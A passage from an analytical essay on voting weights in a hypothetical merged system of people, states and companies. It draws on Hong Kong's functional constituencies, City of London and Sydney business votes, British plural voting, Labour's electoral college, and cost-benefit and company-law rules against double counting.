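If everyone votes for the option that serves her better, the option with the larger sum of f(Iᵢ) always wins, because the votes on each side add up to that side's total gain. The rule therefore avoids the cycles that can occur under ordinary majority voting, where x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

But a merged system that compares utilities already includes these gains. Suppose a site could remain a factory or become a clinic. One shareholder gains 4 units of utility if it remains a factory, and six neighbours gain 1 each if it becomes a clinic. The clinic wins by 6 to 4 whether people vote in proportion to their stakes or the system adds up their utilities. If the system adds utilities and also multiplies each person's utility by her stake, the factory gets 4 × 4 = 16 points and the clinic gets 6. The shareholder then wins because the system counts the size of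 her gain twice, once in her utility and once in her weight.

Stake-based weights would make sense if the parties had first rescaled everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1. If the factory and the clinic were the only two options, rescaling would make every person's gain equal to 1 and hide the shareholder's larger stake. Multiplying by stakes would then restore the original 6 to 4.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey define stakes in terms of human flourishing, as a theory of justice would measure it, rather than money. Suppose f is the square root, and a decision raises a rich shareholder's flourishing score from 100 to 121 and lowers a worker's from 9 to 4. The shareholder's gain of 21 counts as 11 − 10 = 1, and the worker's loss of 5 counts as 3 − 2 = 1. They should therefore have equal voting weights, although the shareholder's change is about four times as large. The workers of a firm may therefore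 have a stronger claim than its investors, especially investors like Ana, whose savings her fund has spread over several hundred companies. Brighouse and Fleurbaey list the capitalist firm among the associations that fall short of their principle, and they reject the idea that the freedom to quit makes up for having no say, because people who quit often lose a great deal.

The theorem requires a new set of weights for every pair of options. A shareholder may have a large stake in a decision about her firm and hardly any in one about hospitals or schools, so the principle does not support giving her a fixed weight on every question. Counting people again through their state raises a similar problem. Brighouse and Fleurbaey see local self-government as an application of their principle, because local decisions mainly affect local people. But Robert Goodin argues in *Studies on the Democratic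 Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022), a volume on who should have a vote, that living close together was only ever a rough sign that people affect one another, and that globalisation has made it less reliable. Citizenship may therefore be a poor guide to who has the most at stake in a merged system with worldwide effects.

If shareholders deserve more weight on some question, it should go to them rather than to the firm, because the principle is about individuals' stakes. The choice makes no difference if the company's aims are exactly those of its owners. Otherwise, weight for the firm also gives more influence to its managers or its separate aims, which no shareholder's stake justifies.

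A firm could reply that it acts as a trustee for its owners. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow trustees, but only for people who cannot adequately represent themselves. Someone with a third of the required competence would keep a third of her power, and a trustee would exercise the rest for her, so her interests would still count once. Ana could similarly let her fund exercise part of her weight, as long as the system subtracted that part from the weight she exercises directly.

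Other philosophers, including Niko Kolodny and Elizabeth Anderson, both quoted in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, think everyone with a say should have an equal say. The worry is that a person with two votes has power over a person with one. The article argues that unequal votes don't have this effect when they follow unequal stakes. That is easier to believe when different people have the larger stake on different questions than when the same wealthy shareholders have it nearly every time. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby accept unequal votes but think Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of weighting them faces serious objections. They defend another criterion, which they connect to personal autonomy.

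### Adding weights or requiring two majorities

The arguments so far give little support to adding a state's weight to its citizens' weights. Habermas's concern for self-government does support using states as a separate check. A rule that requires two separate majorities, such as one of people and one of states, is called a concurrent majority. Federalist 62 describes the American Congress this way, since a law needs a majority of the people's representatives and then a majority of the states' representatives. Habermas (2014), in *Democracy in Europe*, likewise wanted EU decisions in every area of policy to require approval from both the Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit.

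Most Council decisions need the support of at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Every person counts in both tests, once as a member of a state and once as part of the population, but a proposal must pass each test separately. Suppose 13 of the 27 states, with 90 per cent of the population, support one proposal, and 15 states, with 66 per cent, support another. The first fails because it has only 48 per cent of the states, and the second passes with 56 per cent. If the rule added the percentages instead, the first would win by 138 to 122.

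Here is the ten-person example again, in which A's four citizens want X and B's six want Y:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Count people only | Y wins, 6 to 4 |
| Add people and states | Y wins, 11 to 9 |
| Add people, states and the company | X wins, 14 to 11 |
| Require a majority of people and a majority of states | Neither passes |

Six of the ten people support Y, but only one of the two states does. The other four people and the other state support X. Under the concurrent majority, the company's owners gain no extra influence through their company, and state A can stop Y but cannot impose X.

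If neither option passes, the outcome depends on the default. If X is already in force, A's citizens get everything they want by refusing to change it. If the default instead gives each person 0.2, the ten people get a total of 2, when Y would have given them 6, so the two states have a reason to bargain. If each state negotiates for its average citizen and they can agree on a lottery, the Nash solution gives X and Y an even chance, although more people want Y. A veto can therefore have the same effect in negotiations as giving each state equal weight, even though it adds nothing to a sum of utilities.

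The check also protects people unequally. With only two states, a proposal needs both to win a majority of states. If a state supports a proposal only when more than half of its citizens do, two of A's four citizens can block a proposal that the other eight people want, while blocking one in B takes three of its six citizens. States could also gain from splitting up. If B divided into two states of three people each, Y would pass, because it would have two of the three states and six of the ten people.

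One argument for accepting some of this inequality is that it can protect minorities that keep losing. If A and B disagree about every question and the stakes are always equal, A's citizens will never get their way under a simple count, even though each of them has a full vote. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that the usual majoritarian view of democracy overlooks this inequality, and that federalism need not depart from democracy. A veto for A would give its citizens some influence, but it would do nothing for a permanent minority inside B, and A would keep the veto even if its citizens usually won. The argument supports protecting persistent minorities, which states do only where their borders happen to match those minorities.

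A referendum in each state would be a better check than a vote by its government, at least on the largest decisions. In RevDem's *Citizens as Masters of the EU Treaties* (2021), Patberg accuses national governments of usurping constituent power, because they decide on the EU's institutions and therefore on their own role in them. The Council's population test has a similar weakness, because a minister's vote counts for the state's whole population, including the citizens who disagree. A government with aims of its own could even block something that all its citizens wanted.

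Concurrent majorities suit decisions *about* a merged system, such as whether to create it or change its weights. These are also the decisions that constituent power covers. A system that maximises a weighted sum doesn't need majorities to choose between hospitals and factories. The people of each state could refuse to join unless the founding agreement protected their constitution. Once running, the system could still give the state no weight and count each of its citizens once. Eriksen (2019), in *Founding Democracy in the European Union*, warns that giving states a share of sovereignty from the start risks pre-empting democracy. A permanent veto over every later change to the weights would carry that risk. The risk would be much smaller with a founding veto that expired or covered only the protected constitutions.

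## Why the extra weight favours organised groups

In the ten-person example, the company's weight went only to its two owners. A merged system that gave weight to real states and companies would also help some people far more than others, because people differ in how many organisations they belong to, how much say they have inside them, and how easily they could found new ones.

### Unequal membership

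People who belong to no weighted collective have only their direct weight, and giving weight to companies would leave many people in that position because they own no shares. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, about 42 per cent of American families owned no shares, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts. The Federal Reserve also estimates that in recent years the wealthiest tenth of households has held nearly nine-tenths of all household-owned shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half about 1 per cent.

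Suppose a merged system divided three quarters of its weight equally among these households and gave the other quarter to companies that represent only their owners' wishes. If the top tenth owned 90 per cent of the shares and the poorer half owned 1 per cent, the top tenth would get 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 per cent of the total weight. The poorer half would get 37.5 + 0.25 = 37.75 per cent, although it has five times as many households. A household in the top tenth would therefore count about four times as much as one in the poorer half.

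These estimates list pension rights separately, so they leave out much of what people like Ana own through a fund. Including pensions would narrow the gap but not close it, because people with low pay or irregular work save little for retirement.

Giving weight to a country's companies can also give weight to people in other countries. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that investors abroad held about 58 per cent of the shares in quoted British companies at the end of 2022. A negotiator who asked for weight for these companies to help the British would mostly be helping investors abroad.

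States cover people more evenly, but they don't cover everyone. The UN refugee agency counted about 4.4 million stateless people at the end of 2024, and the true number is higher because many governments don't keep count. A dual citizen has a share in two states. A government that refuses to recognise some of its residents as citizens would also deny them indirect weight, so the people with the most to fear from a state would get nothing from its weight.

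### Who decides what a collective asks for

Belonging to a collective helps a person only if the collective asks for something she wants. The total-weight formula understates the advantage large owners have in this respect. Someone with 51 per cent of a company's votes can usually decide its policy alone, but the formula credits her with only 51 per cent of its weight.

Chains of companies can widen this difference between ownership and control. Hong Kong reserves some seats in its legislature for business sectors, and in many of these sectors the companies themselves are the voters. Webb-site's *Corporate Voting in HK Elections* (2005), an investigation by a website on corporate governance, traced the owners of the companies that could vote in the transport sector. One of the voters was a driving school. The businessman Cheung Chung Kiu had 38 per cent of a company that had 34 per cent of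 a second, which had 29.9 per cent of a third, which owned 70 per cent of the school. If we treat all of these as ordinary shareholdings, his stake in the school was

0.38 × 0.34 × 0.299 × 0.70 ≈ 2.7 per cent.

Webb-site nevertheless listed the school under his name, because the largest shareholder in a company can often control it with much less than half the shares. If a merged system gave the school a weight of 5, looking through the chain would assign 0.14 of it to him, but he might be able to direct all 5.

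Leaders can have a similar advantage in organisations that nobody owns. When Britain's Labour Party chose a deputy leader in 1981, trade unions had 40 per cent of the votes, and each union cast its votes as a block. The transport workers' union backed Tony Benn in the final round, although a consultation of its members had favoured Denis Healey. The leaders of the public employees' union also preferred Benn, but they held a ballot and their members chose Healey. Healey won by 50.4 per cent to 49.6. If the public employees' union had followed its leaders' preference, Benn would very probably have won, even with every member's views unchanged.

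### Why small groups organise more easily

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some groups organise and others don't. A member who pays for lobbying bears the cost herself but shares the benefit with everyone in the group, including those who paid nothing. So each member has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay, which is known as free riding.

A clause in a merger agreement might be worth 2 million dollars to each of five companies and cost ten million people 2 dollars each. If negotiating the clause cost 1 million dollars, any one of the companies would profit even if it paid the whole bill, so one of them would probably pay it. The ten million people would lose twice as much as the companies gained, and could match the companies' spending with 10 cents each. But no individual's 10 cents would make a difference, and collecting the money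 would be expensive.

Lefebvre and Martimort's *When Olson Meets Dahl* (2019) qualifies this. In its model, two groups with opposing interests offer a policy-maker money for the decisions they prefer. Only the members know what a policy is worth to them, so they can understate it and pay less. If everybody knew, a group could charge each member accordingly and free riding would disappear. To get honest answers, the group has to let members keep part of their gain, and it can form only if its influence is worth more than this costs.

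The amount that the organiser of a large group can collect depends on the member with the least at stake. If some of a thousand people would gain 10 from a policy and others nothing, everyone can claim to gain nothing, and the organiser collects almost no money. If everybody is known to gain at least 2, nobody can plausibly claim less, and the organiser can collect 2,000. Lefebvre and Martimort conclude that a minimum stake for each member, rather than small size itself, helps a group to form.

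In their model, each group's strength also depends on its rival's. A group has more reason to organise if its rival would otherwise get a policy that the group strongly dislikes. But a coalition whose members share information can worsen free riding among its competitors, and may keep some out altogether.

Large groups may also have an advantage because they can divide the work among more people. As Lefebvre and Martimort note, Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray showed in 2001 that Olson's conclusion depends on how quickly the work gets harder for each person as she does more of it. If a person's tenth hour of campaigning is much harder than her first, a thousand people giving one hour each can do as much as a hundred people giving ten hours each, with much less strain overall.

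Citizens have already solved much of Olson's problem, because a state can tax them to pay for negotiators. Patients, tenants and users of AI systems are spread across many countries and have nothing comparable. A merger that gave weight to existing collectives would leave these groups out. Its effects would also last longer than those of ordinary lobbying, because a company has to lobby again for each new law, whereas a weight won at the founding of a merged system would affect every later decision.

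### Hong Kong's votes for organisations

Every registered voter in Hong Kong can vote in a geographical constituency. Some can also vote in a functional constituency, which represents a profession or an industry. Lawyers and teachers vote as individuals, but in transport, finance and many other industries the voters are companies and associations. A person who casts a company's vote therefore also has a vote of her own.

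Giving each organisation one vote rewards people for founding more organisations. Webb-site found that the number of voters in the transport constituency grew from 137 in 1998 to 182 in 2004, with no comparable growth in the industry. Of the 191 organisations eligible at the time, 36 were taxi associations, 19 were minibus associations and 10 represented driving instructors. Many probably shared members. One family had stakes in 11 of the voting companies. By 2025 the constituency had 217 voters, according to the Electoral Affairs Commission's *Breakdown of Electors in the Final Register of Functional Constituencies*.

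The Electoral Affairs Commission generally lets a person or organisation register in only one functional constituency, but that rule didn't prevent this. As the South China Morning Post pointed out, many Hong Kong companies had dozens or even hundreds of subsidiaries, and each was legally a separate body. This is the false-name problem from bargaining theory, but with real companies instead of invented identities.

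States also owned some of the voting organisations. Webb-site found that the Hong Kong government controlled three of the transport voters, including the airport authority. Two port operators, one owned by the government of Dubai and the other by the government of Singapore, together owned all of another transport voter. Singapore's citizens therefore had a tiny indirect stake in a vote for Hong Kong's legislature, even if they had never been there.

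Opponents of the government tried to use the same rule. Registered trade unions elect the three labour seats, and a union must operate for a year before it can vote, according to The Standard's *Profusion of unions to reshape political landscape*. After the protests of 2019, activists set out to found new unions. Monthly applications rose from one in June to 978 some months later, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anti-government activists' plan to win key Legislative Council seats in 2020 elections* (2020), but a minister warned that officials could approve only a fraction in time. Natalie Wong later reported that about 80 per cent of the 4,289 applications from a single year were still pending. New organisations bring influence only if the registrar accepts them, so the rule favours groups with money and official approval.

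Beijing changed the system in 2021. The legislature now has 90 seats, and an Election Committee of up to 1,500 people chooses 40 of them. The table combines these rules with the 2025 register totals that the government published in *Final elector registers released* (2025).

| Who votes | Number of voters | Seats | Voters per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone registered, by area | 4,138,992 people | 20 | about 207,000 |
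| Members of certain professions and bodies | 185,277 people | 9 | about 20,600 |
| Companies, associations and unions | 8,397 organisations | 21 | about 400 |
| Election Committee | up to 1,500 people | 40 | about 38 |

The 8,397 organisations fill one more seat than the 4.1 million people do. In the smallest sector, technology and innovation, 71 organisations elect a member.

FactWire's *41 Privileged voters' power is 7,200 times a single-vote holder's* (2021) measured how much influence people gain from holding several votes. Its reporters compared names, addresses and company records across the registers and found at least 41 people with four votes each: one for their area, one on the Election Committee, one as an individual in a functional constituency and one for an organisation. More than 650 people had three. FactWire divided each constituency's seats by its voters and added up the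 results for each person. Together, the 41 had 1.47 per cent of the influence over who sat in the legislature, and each had about 7,200 times as much as a citizen with one vote.

Most of that advantage came from a single vote, the one that came with a place on the Election Committee. That vote was worth about 0.031 per cent of the legislature, while the average total for the 41 was 0.036 per cent. If the government had cancelled their other three votes, they would still have had over 6,000 times an ordinary citizen's influence. Limiting each person to one vote would have done little to reduce the inequality unless the votes also had equal weight.

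Before 2021, Hong Kong's functional constituencies clearly changed election results. In the 2004 election, pro-democracy candidates won 18 of the 30 geographical seats but only 25 of the 60 seats overall. The Jamestown Foundation's *Functional Constituencies And Hong Kong's Legco Elections* (2004) reported that eleven of the functional seats had gone to candidates without a vote. The government and its business allies gained. The professions in which thousands of individuals voted tended to elect democrats, so the advantage came mainly from the votes of organisations.

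The same organisations also had a veto. A motion from an ordinary member needed a concurrent majority, meaning a majority of the geographical members and a majority of the functional members. Fifteen of the 30 functional members could therefore block a motion. A monitoring group cited in the South China Morning Post's *'Split voting' and abstentions kill record number of Legco proposals* counted 98 motions in one session that failed only because of this rule. A concurrent majority can protect self-government when the second body represents whole peoples, but in Hong Kong it gave a veto to a small group of people, most of whom could already vote for the geographical members.

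The 2021 election is a poor test of the newer rules because the authorities screened all the candidates and government supporters won nearly every seat.

### Business votes in London and Sydney

The City of London, the capital's financial district, has far more workers than residents, and both can vote for its council. Under an Act of 2002, an employer can name one worker as a voter for every five it has, up to 50 workers, and one more for every 50 after that. Democracy Club (2024), a group that publishes information about British elections, stresses that the workers vote rather than the firms, and that the ballot is secret. Employers therefore can't check how the workers they named voted. A worker who lives elsewhere can also vote in council elections where they live.

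The formula limits the power of large firms, but it also gives more voters to a workforce that is split among several firms. A firm with 1,000 workers gets 10 + 19 = 29 voters. Twenty independent firms of 50 workers get 10 each, or 200 in total.

Workers made up about two thirds of the electorate in 2017, according to a BBC figure that Democracy Club cites. One councillor estimated that her ward had four residents, the same as the number of councillors it elected. The business vote therefore decides who wins in most of the City. Residents might have chosen differently, since all seven seats Labour won in 2025 were in the residential wards of Cripplegate and Aldersgate (PubAffairs Network, 2025). Employers clearly gain influence over who votes, but because the ballot is secret, it is uncertain how much influence they gain over policy.

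Sydney went further and gave businesses more votes than residents. In 1998 the state of New South Wales limited every business to one vote in the city's elections, according to City Hub's *A history of the business vote*. In 2014 it raised the limit to two and made voting compulsory for non-resident owners and tenants of business premises. A corporation could nominate two people to vote in its place. The number of non-residents on the roll rose from 1,709 in 2012 to almost 23,000 in 2016, according to a resolution of the City of Sydney.

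Many people saw the change as an attempt to remove the Lord Mayor, Clover Moore, an independent whom conservative politicians and newspapers disliked. But she won in 2016. The Tally Room, an Australian elections website, records that her first-preference vote rose by about 6.5 percentage points that year and that her team gained a council seat. She won again in 2021, with 43 per cent of first preferences.

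One reason is that many businesses didn't use their votes. Crikey noticed that the roll grew by nearly 40,000 between the two elections while the number of ordinary votes hardly changed, and thought that a 55-dollar fine hadn't worried many business owners. The NSW Government's *Fairer democratic elections to return for City of Sydney* (2023) reports that after the 2021 election, the state sent notices for failing to vote to 18,501 non-residential electors, or 39 per cent of them.

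Another possible reason is that businesses disagreed with the people who claimed to be helping them. *City of Sydney Amendment Bill 2023* (Greenwich, 2023) quotes a business leader saying that firms had used their two votes for Moore. Greenwich is Moore's political ally, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the results. Parliament repealed the two-vote rule in September 2023, after it had cost the city 9.7 million dollars to set up and about a million a year to run.

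Sydney's experience shows that extra weight does not always change decisions. Its effect depends on whether the people who get it want something different from everybody else, and on whether they vote. In a merged system, the weight would apply automatically, without anyone having to vote. The thousands of Sydney businesses that preferred a fine to voting would have had their full influence on every decision.

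### Plural voting in Britain

For much longer, Britain gave some people extra votes in national elections. Before the First World War, a man who met the property qualification in several constituencies could vote in all of them. These plural voters numbered around half a million in an electorate of fewer than eight million. The Liberals believed that most were Conservatives, and in 1906 the House of Commons passed a bill to end the practice. The House of Lords, where the Conservatives had a large majority, rejected it.

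A reform in 1918 limited everyone to two votes, one at home and one for business premises or a university degree. Graduates elected their own members, who held twelve seats by the 1940s. These votes didn't stop Labour from winning by a landslide in 1945, although it won none of the university seats.

Parliament abolished both kinds of second vote in 1948. At the next election, in February 1950, Labour won 315 of the 625 seats, five more than all the other parties together. If the university seats had still existed and had again gone to other candidates, Labour would have faced 322 opponents and had no majority. A second vote that makes no difference in a landslide can therefore decide a close election, and nobody can know in advance whether an election will be close.

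### Labour's three equal sections

From 1993, Labour chose its leader through an electoral college with three sections. One third of the result depended on members of the British and European parliaments, one third on party members, and one third on members of affiliated organisations, mostly trade unions. A party member who also belonged to a union could vote in both sections, and a member of parliament could vote in all three.

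In 2010 the last two candidates for Labour leader were the brothers Ed and David Miliband. David led in the first three rounds but lost in the last, according to the BBC's *Labour leadership results*. Landin's *Undermining the Unions* gives Ed's final share in each section.

| Section | Ed Miliband | David Miliband |
|---|---|---|
| Members of parliament | 46.6% | 53.4% |
| Party members | 45.6% | 54.4% |
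| Affiliated organisations | 59.8% | 40.2% |
| Average of the three | 50.7% | 49.3% |

Ed lost two of the three sections but won overall because his lead in the third was larger. YouGov's *How Ed Miliband won* (2010) concluded that David would have won if only members of parliament had voted, or if only party members had voted, with one vote each.

Judging by the party's full figures, counting people twice because they belonged to both the party and a union probably made little difference. In the last round Ed received 175,519 votes and David 147,220, so Ed would have won by about 28,000 if Labour had ignored the sections and counted every ballot equally. Removing second ballots would have reversed that lead only if people who voted more than once had favoured Ed by an enormous margin, and party members as a whole preferred David. The result depended on whether union members who hadn't joined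 the party had a say at all.

The sections made votes very unequal. The 262 members of parliament who voted in the last round had the same total weight as about 123,000 party members or about 200,000 affiliated voters. One of their votes was worth about 470 party members' votes or 760 affiliated ones. By comparison, a party member who also voted through a union had only about 1.6 times the weight of one who didn't.

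Labour abolished the sections in 2014 and gave everybody one vote of equal value. Union members could take part only if they signed up individually. Wickham-Jones (2015), in *Trade union members did not shape the Labour leadership result*, found that they cast 17 per cent of the votes at the next leadership election. Affiliated organisations had previously been guaranteed a third of the result. Jeremy Corbyn won with 59.5 per cent, and would have won without the union members' votes. The reform removed the double vote but still allowed workers to organise, since unions could recruit and campaign.

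### Organised interests in American politics

Groups can also gain influence without votes of their own. The best-known attempt to measure this is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 questions about proposed policies from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each policy within four years. They then compared the outcomes with the preferences of middle-income and high-income people and the positions of major interest groups.

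In a single statistical model of all three, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated effect on the chance of adoption was 0.76 for affluent citizens and 0.56 for interest groups. For average citizens it was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Business groups had a larger effect than mass-membership groups, such as unions. The positions of mass-membership groups agreed only weakly with what average citizens wanted, and those of business groups tended slightly to oppose it.

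Omar Bashir (2015) pointed out that the model explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and argued that it could easily miss real influence by average citizens because their preferences are so similar to those of the affluent. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of affluent and middle-income people disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The affluent got their way on 53 per cent of these, and the middle-income group on 47 per cent. Peter Enns (2015) argued that average citizens mostly get the policies they want even if the government listens only to the rich, since the two groups tend to want the same things.

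Research on other countries also suggests a modest difference. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024), by Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell, compares policies with public opinion in many countries.

These criticisms weaken the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence. They affect the finding about interest groups less, because most concern the comparison between middle-income and rich Americans. But that finding could overstate groups' power if groups choose to support policies that are likely to pass anyway.

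Enns's point also applies to a merged system. Unequal weights do little harm when people agree, but they matter on questions where organised and unorganised people want different things. These would include how to divide the gains from the merger and whether to change the weights.

If organised groups already influence governments, giving organisations their own weights would add to their advantage. A state's weight would partly promote the aims of any company that had successfully lobbied it, and the company would also have a weight of its own. Lovett and Riedener's concern that votes for organisations would push policy further towards what those organisations want applies here, though the evidence doesn't show how far.

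### When organisation protects weak groups

Organisation also helps people who would otherwise have very little power. An employer can easily fire one worker who asks for higher pay, but can't replace the whole workforce so quickly. Small island states had almost no influence over climate talks individually, but their alliance helped get the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 °C into the 2015 Paris Agreement. An indigenous nation may be a permanent minority in the state that took its land, so its members' individual votes may never be enough to protect their language or territory.

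Taking weight away from all collectives could therefore leave the weak worse off, because a large company would still have lawyers, data centres and allies in government, while a union without a formal role might lose most of its influence.

But protecting a group doesn't always require counting its members twice. In New Zealand, voters of Māori descent can choose between the general electoral roll and a Māori roll with its own seats in parliament. Those on the Māori roll elect representatives who answer to Māori voters, and each person still votes in only one kind of constituency. In Norway, the Sámi vote for the national parliament and also for their own parliament, which the government must consult on matters that affect them. This second vote gives them an additional voice on those matters without increasing their weight on others.

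Extra weight is easier to justify when it corrects a shortfall in members' direct weights. In a merger between 100 employees and 10 owners, for example, each person should have a weight of 1, but the owners have better negotiators and get the employees' combined weight reduced from 100 to 70. Giving the employees' union a weight of 30 would bring their total back to 100. But if the rule gave every organisation a weight of 30, the owners could found an association and raise their own total from 10 to 40, so each owner would count four times as much as each employee.

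The defence of extra weight therefore holds only for groups whose members have too little weight without it, and a rule open to every organisation can't single those groups out. The members also need real control over what the organisation asks for. An election among them, like the union ballot of 1981, is better evidence of that control than a leader's statement. In the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong's new opposition unions take activism into battle*, older opposition unions complained that each union had one vote in electing a government labour board, while workers had none. Giving unions extra weight under that rule would have strengthened whoever ran the most unions, even if most workers belonged to other unions.

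The correction should also end when the disadvantage does. If a later agreement restored the employees' direct weight to 100, the union's 30 would give each of them 1.3 times the weight of an owner. The union would probably resist giving up the 30, as the House of Lords resisted ending plural voting, so the parties would do better to write an end date, or a test for ending the correction, into the original agreement.

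## Ways to remove the duplicate weight

Most duplicate weight doesn't compensate anyone for a loss, though a temporary weight for a union can make up for what its members lost in a negotiation. In the ten-person example, Y wins 6 to 4 if the system counts only people, but X wins 14 to 11 if the two states and the company also have a weight of 5 each. Negotiators could try several remedies to restore the first result. These differ mainly in how much someone has to know about people, owners and organisations before applying them.

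### Counting people and using organisations as evidence

The simplest remedy gives every person a weight of 1 and every collective a weight of 0, so Y wins by 6 to 4. The system doesn't need to know who owns what, but it does need to know what each person wants, and states and companies can still help with that. Ana may never have thought about port fees or patent law, but her government's policies and her fund's votes at company meetings are evidence about what would suit her. The system can combine this evidence with her own answers when it estimates her utility function. The evidence may be wrong, but her utility function enters the total only once, however many organisations claim to speak for her.

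People can still lose influence when the evidence about their wishes is poor. Suppose A's four citizens have told the system that they want X. B's six citizens all want Y, but the system has only their government's reports, which are right about 70 per cent of citizens. The system should then credit each of the six with an expected utility of 0.7 for Y and 0.3 for X. Together they add 4.2 to Y and 1.8 to X, and X wins by 5.8 to 4.2. Y would win only if the reports were right about more than five citizens in six. People whose wishes reach the system through an unreliable government therefore have less influence than a weight of 1 suggests. The system can correct this by asking them directly.

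This remedy also gives a state nothing for itself, so a state that could block the merger may refuse to sign. Negotiators could respond by guaranteeing that state's citizens at least what they would have without a merger, as in Ray and Vohra's bargaining model. Citizens who want to protect their own parliament would still need a veto over the founding agreement.

### Tracing every weight back to a person

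A state might insist on having its own weight in the treaty. The parties could accept this, trace the collectives' weights back to people, and adjust the direct weights until everybody's total is 1. In the example, each shareholder gets 3.75 through her state and company, so her direct weight has to be −2.75. A's other two citizens need −0.25 each, and B's citizens need 0.17 each. Y again wins by 6 to 4.

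Few people would sign a treaty that gave them a negative weight, even a harmless one. The parties can avoid negative weights by reducing the collectives' weights first. If the states and the company each have a weight of 4/3, a shareholder gets a weight of 1 through them and needs a direct weight of 0. A's other citizens need direct weights of 0.67, and B's need 0.78.

If every collective's utility function is an average of its members' functions, this remedy leads to the same decisions as counting only people, but takes much more work. If a collective's function isn't an average, the decisions can be wrong. Suppose two of B's citizens switch to X, so that X has six supporters and Y has four, but B's government puts all its weight behind Y. With collective weights of 5 and matching direct weights, Y wins by 5.67 to 4.33. With collective weights of 4/3, X wins by 5.56 to 4.44. Smaller collective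 weights reduce the error, and a weight of zero removes it.

Tracing also depends on knowing who the owners are. Suppose one of the two registered shareholders secretly holds her half of the company for a citizen of B. Even with the smaller collective weights, the adjustment then gives both of them the wrong total weight, 1.67 for the hidden owner and 0.33 for the registered shareholder. With the original weights of 5, he would have 3.5 and she would have −1.5, so the system would work against her.

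Existing registers would not reveal most of these cases. Britain's public register of people with significant control covers those who have more than 25 per cent of a company's shares or votes. Four people with exactly a quarter each would not be listed for their shares, and neither would Ana, whose stake is tiny. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened similar registers to the general public, because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. A merged system would need far more detailed records from every country where a company has owners.

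Even complete records don't settle how to divide a company's weight when deducting it from its owners. Suppose a company has a weight of 5 and two owners, one with 80 per cent of the shares and the other with 20, who each have a direct weight of 1. If the company's aims follow the shares, it adds 4 to the first owner's weight and 1 to the second's. Dividing the deduction equally would take 2.5 from each, leaving the first with a total of 2.5 and the second with −0.5. But if the larger owner controls the company completely, all 5 go to her, and dividing the deduction by shares is also wrong, because it would leave her with 2 and the other owner with 0.

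Everyone is meant to end up with a total weight of 1 whether the system divides an organization's weight by heads or by shares, so dividing by heads does not make the result more equal. The system only has to divide the weight accurately, which means by heads for a cooperative in which each member has one vote, and by shares for a company whose managers serve owners in proportion to their stakes. For a company with a dominant owner, the system has to find out who really decides.

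### How cost-benefit analysis treats a firm's gains

Economists face a similar problem when they estimate whether a road or a railway is worth building. Cost-benefit analysis adds up a project's gains and losses in money, and the analyst has to decide whose to include. Zerbe (2018), in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, mentions the usual advice to count effects "to whomsoever they accrue", but explains that analysts need a more precise rule about who has standing, which, as in court, determines who counts.

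Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, describe several ways people can have standing. They may take part in the decision. The analyst may count their preferences, or their welfare if they cannot express preferences. Others they did not choose may also represent them. Ana qualifies in at least three ways, since she votes, has preferences and depends on fund managers she never chose. But standing only determines whether she is counted, so qualifying in several ways doesn't mean counting her more than once.

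Suppose a new road saves a haulage firm 100 a year. Competition forces the firm to pass 40 on to customers through lower prices, its drivers get 20 more in wages, the treasury gets 10 in tax, and the owners keep 30. An analyst can record 100 for the firm, or divide the same 100 among customers, drivers, taxpayers and owners. Recording both would count the road's benefit twice.

Tracing the firm's money to its shareholders also raises questions about standing that the firm's total hides. If half the shares belong to people abroad and only residents have standing, the road is worth 85. Whittington and MacRae include foreigners among their difficult cases. They thought that analysts cannot always resolve such problems but should deal with them openly, partly by discussing them with politicians.

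*The Green Book (2026)* is the UK government's guide to appraising public projects. Ministers set the objectives, and the guide gives officials a framework for comparing ways to achieve them. An article in Prospect defends this kind of appraisal partly because it helps to prevent double counting, which the article calls "surprisingly difficult to avoid". In its example, supporters of a new railway claim benefits from both faster journeys and higher land prices near the stations. The land is worth more because the journeys are faster, so they may count only one of these benefits. Similarly, a company's share price reflects its profits, so only one of the two should be counted.

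Tracing weights differs from tracing gains because people can gain from a firm without receiving any of its weight. The haulage firm's customers gain 40 from the road, but if the firm pursues only profit, none of its weight in a merged system goes to them, so the system should deduct nothing from their direct weights. Their own utility functions already include the cheaper deliveries, as the drivers' include the wages and the owners' include the dividends. Once the system has counted all of these, a separate entry for the firm adds nothing, which favours the first remedy over elaborate tracing.

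### Reflective loss in English law

A third remedy lets a person keep several channels but allows any given claim to be made through only one of them. The rule on reflective loss in English company law works this way. When somebody harms a company, its shares usually lose value, but shareholders can't sue for that loss if it only reflects the company's own.

The rule began with *Prudential v Newman Industries* (1982). Paul Davies, a company law scholar, explains the case in *Reflecting on 'Sevilleja v Marex Financial'* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2020). Directors transferred one of their company's assets too cheaply to an affiliated company in financial trouble, and got the shareholders' approval with a misleading circular. This wronged both the company and its shareholders. The Court of Appeal reasoned that if the company recovered its loss, the shares would recover their value too. But paying the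 shareholders would return nothing to the company.

In *Johnson v Gore Wood*, the House of Lords applied the rule to a claim against an outside firm of solicitors. Under Lord Bingham's version, quoted in IR Global's *Sevilleja v Marex Reflective Loss*, only the company can sue for a loss caused by a breach of duty to it. Lord Millett gave a broader reason for the rule, which was to prevent a wrongdoer from paying twice for the same damage (double recovery). Later courts followed Lord Millett and extended the rule.

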